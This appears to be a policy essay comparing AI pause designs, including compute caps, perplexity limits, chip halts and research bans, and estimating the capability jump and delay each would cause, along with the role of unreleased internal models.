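The simplest design limits how much compute a company may use to train one model. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early draft of such a rule and borrows principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

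Most AI researchers would probably stay in their jobs under a cap, because they would still have plenty to do. *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?* (Charlie_Guthmann, 2026) lists some of this work, including fine-tuning existing models, improving the software around them and using data centres more efficiently. Companies would move their chips to serving customers and running small experiments, much as OpenAI did with Sora's chips. When the cap ended, more methods would be waiting for a large test, and the people who had developed them would still be in their jobs.

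Inspectors could verify a cap on training compute fairly well because a frontier training run occupies thousands of chips for months. But the same amount of compute would produce better models every year. The most detailed recent proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, then after two years a run just under that limit will produce a model as good as one that would have taken 9 × 10²⁴ calculations at the start. That is about twice the compute behind DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model from early 2025.

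A limit on what a model can do would avoid this problem. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested one in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He proposes that companies compare their models by *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and agree not to go below a certain level until they have better ways to monitor their models. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects major new capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. If that uses natural logarithms, the model would give the correct next token a chance of about 50% on average.

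Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a researcher who considers a limit on perplexity much better than a limit on compute, because much recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently. Davidmanheim objects that companies divide text into tokens differently. If one company uses twice as many tokens for the same text, its log-perplexity per token will be half as high even if its model is no better. Companies could correct for that by measuring per character. A harder problem is that models also improve through reinforcement learning after pretraining, so a limit on perplexity alone would miss some of the gains.

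### A halt to chip growth

A government could instead stop data centre construction or AI chip production. AI researchers would keep their jobs and their existing chips, while chip engineers would move to other products.

With compute scarce, companies would probably cancel more of their compute-hungry projects, which would be good candidates for revival once chips were plentiful again.

This would be the easiest design to verify. A few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and large data centres are visible from space.

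The AI Futures Model, which simulates how AI might come to automate AI research, gives some idea of how much a chip halt would slow progress. In early 2026 one of its developers used it to check a guess by Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure. Habryka thought that without growing compute, AI would progress at about a quarter of its normal speed. That would be the speed if half of all progress comes directly from more compute, and about half of the remaining, algorithmic progress also depends on growing compute.

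The developer used settings chosen by Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group behind the model. With these settings, the model normally predicts an *automated coder*, an AI that can take over a leading company's programming, in 2030 and superintelligence 1.3 years later. When the developer simulated a stop to all growth in training and experiment compute at the start of 2027, the automated coder arrived in 2039, making the wait from that point about four times as long. Superintelligence followed more than five years later.

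The result depends on how much researchers need compute for their experiments. Based on interviews and surveys, the group assumes that ten times as much experiment compute raises research effort 2.5-fold. A hundred times as many programmers would only double or triple it. Experiment compute was growing about threefold a year and the workforce about twofold. By the developer's rough arithmetic, compute accounted for about 70% of the growth in research effort. Without growth in compute, algorithmic progress would gradually slow to about 30% of its normal rate.

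The length of the delay depends heavily on when growth stops. If it stops at the start of 2029, the automated coder arrives in March 2031, only about a year late, because companies already have most of the chips they need.

Other people in the discussion disagreed about how much time a halt would add. One thought the existing chips might already be enough for superhuman AI, and guessed that ending chip production worldwide would make timelines 1.3 to 3 times as long. Another pointed out that better algorithms would eventually do on one machine what now takes a data centre. Another concern was that the United States would stop alone after provoking China into speeding up.

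The run is useful mainly for showing that the delay depends on when the halt begins, and its dates may already lag behind actual progress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. If so, a halt in 2027 could now be closer to the model's 2029 case, with a delay of one or two years instead of nine.

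### A ban that includes research

As well as capping compute, MIRI's draft agreement would ban research that advances general AI, because limiting only compute would let capabilities keep rising through better algorithms. Scher and colleagues worry about both steady yearly improvement and sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress. A new approach that needed far fewer chips could make the rest of the agreement useless.

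Researchers could still work on specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Others would presumably leave the field, and more of their tacit knowledge would disappear the longer the ban lasted. Code and model weights would survive unless governments ordered companies to delete them. MIRI's proposed ban could last for decades, so the people who eventually resumed the work might never have trained a large model.

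Chips would remain as well. The draft allows companies to keep running existing models, and it tracks new chips without banning them. Groups of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, would have to be in monitored buildings. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that still had its chips could break the agreement quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but the team preferred a less drastic plan with a better chance of adoption.

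The research ban would be the hardest part to verify. Inspectors would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Their work would be somewhat easier because few people have the right skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are thousands or tens of thousands. Training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations would need approval and could use only approved methods.

Smaller runs would need no approval. Sixteen H100s working at 40% of their peak speed would take about 18 days to do 10²² calculations, which is plenty for testing a new idea. The nanoGPT contest, where the training method Muon first proved effective, uses only eight H100s. Someone could therefore make a useful discovery without breaking the hardware limits, and keep it until the ban ended.

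### What companies and governments have proposed

The proposals with the most political support are far weaker than MIRI's. Amodei's September essay called for companies to improve AI models more slowly. The November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), gave principles for legislation and a list of voluntary steps by Anthropic. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits, with safeguards in place before each step up.

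Companies that set their own limit can also drop it when a competitor gets ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. A voluntary limit may therefore be more likely than a law to end suddenly, which is when an overhang matters most.

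Britain plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would cover human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks and protection against misuse. It includes no cap or pause, so it wouldn't create an overhang. It might increase reuse, because developers would have to report incidents quickly and competitors could learn from those reports which methods had gone wrong.

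### A two-year pause in numbers

Suppose the largest training run today uses one unit of effective compute. Training compute for the largest models grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold a year. Without a pause, the largest run in two years will use 25 times as much compute with algorithms nine times as good, for a total of 225 units.

Suppose the world caps training runs at today's size for two years. Algorithms keep improving, so the best new model reaches nine units. The stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, to 6.25 times its present size. If a company gives its largest run the same share of its chips as before once the cap ends, the model reaches 6.25 × 9, or about 56 units. To reach 225, the company would have to use four times that share or train for longer.

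The table compares this with the other designs under two assumptions. In the chip halt, algorithms improve sevenfold instead of ninefold because experiment compute stops growing. In the research ban, algorithms don't improve at all. The last column converts the remaining gap into time at the normal growth rate of 15-fold a year.

| Design | Best model just before the pause ends | First large run afterwards | Jump when the pause ends | Delay compared with no pause |
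|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap | 9 | 56 | 6.25-fold | 6 months |
| Chip halt | 7 | 7 | None | 15 months |
| Training cap and research ban | 1 | 6 | 6.25-fold | 16 months |
| Training cap, research ban and chip halt | 1 | 1 | None | 24 months |

A research ban would leave AI much further behind than a cap alone, but the jump at the end would be just as large if chip production continued. A 6.25-fold jump is about eight months of normal progress at once. The chip halt would cause nearly the same delay as the research ban but no jump, and it would be easier to verify. It therefore looks like the better choice for anyone worried mainly about sudden progress, although chipmakers might need years to return to full production.

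These figures depend on the assumed growth rates, especially for algorithms. The delay from the cap and research ban together falls to about 14 months if algorithms improve twofold a year, and rises to about 18 months if they improve sixfold.

The cap could also cause more delay than the table suggests. Nobody would have tested the new algorithms in a large run, and if half of the ninefold gain failed to carry over, the delay would grow from six months to nine. Demand for chips might fall too. Anthropic spends most of its compute budget on research and development, and a cap might make some of that spending unnecessary.

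Governments could avoid most of the jump by raising the cap gradually. If the cap rose fivefold a year while the stock of chips kept growing 2.5-fold, companies would take more than two and a half years to use up the spare capacity.

### What an unreleased model contributes to the next one

Some companies may hold back their strongest models without any formal pause. Mills reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than those they have released, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Some think the companies should stop training new ones. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

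A model that its owner still uses isn't abandoned, even if the public never sees it. One example is Anthropic's "Model 2", an exploratory model that the company had no plans to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used it and another model, Mythos 5, heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. The code may run the experiments that shape the next model, and the data may help train it. Tests of an unreleased model can also reveal faults to look for in its successors.

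It is hard to say how much this adds. Anthropic described a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though less than the earlier step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. As a rough guide, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research productivity rises 9% with each point on Epoch AI's capability index. By that estimate, if a company's internal model were five points ahead of its public one, its researchers would be about 54% more productive than with the public model alone. The five-point gap is hypothetical, and the estimate may not hold for models this strong.

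Withholding a model reduces what other companies can learn from it, but the company that built it loses much less. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it couldn't rule out critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It released the model on 3 September, and its researchers could presumably learn from it in the meantime. After a longer halt to releases, the next public model would look like a sudden leap, even if progress inside the company had been smooth.

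Internal models also make a training cap less effective, because companies could use them to improve algorithms while the cap was in force. Scher and colleagues want a halt to begin before anyone has trained an AI that can do much of AI research by itself. After that point, they argue, governments would have to control how companies use their existing models as well as what they train. Inspectors can count chips without observing a company's research team, but to enforce limits on use they would have to see what the team uses its models for.
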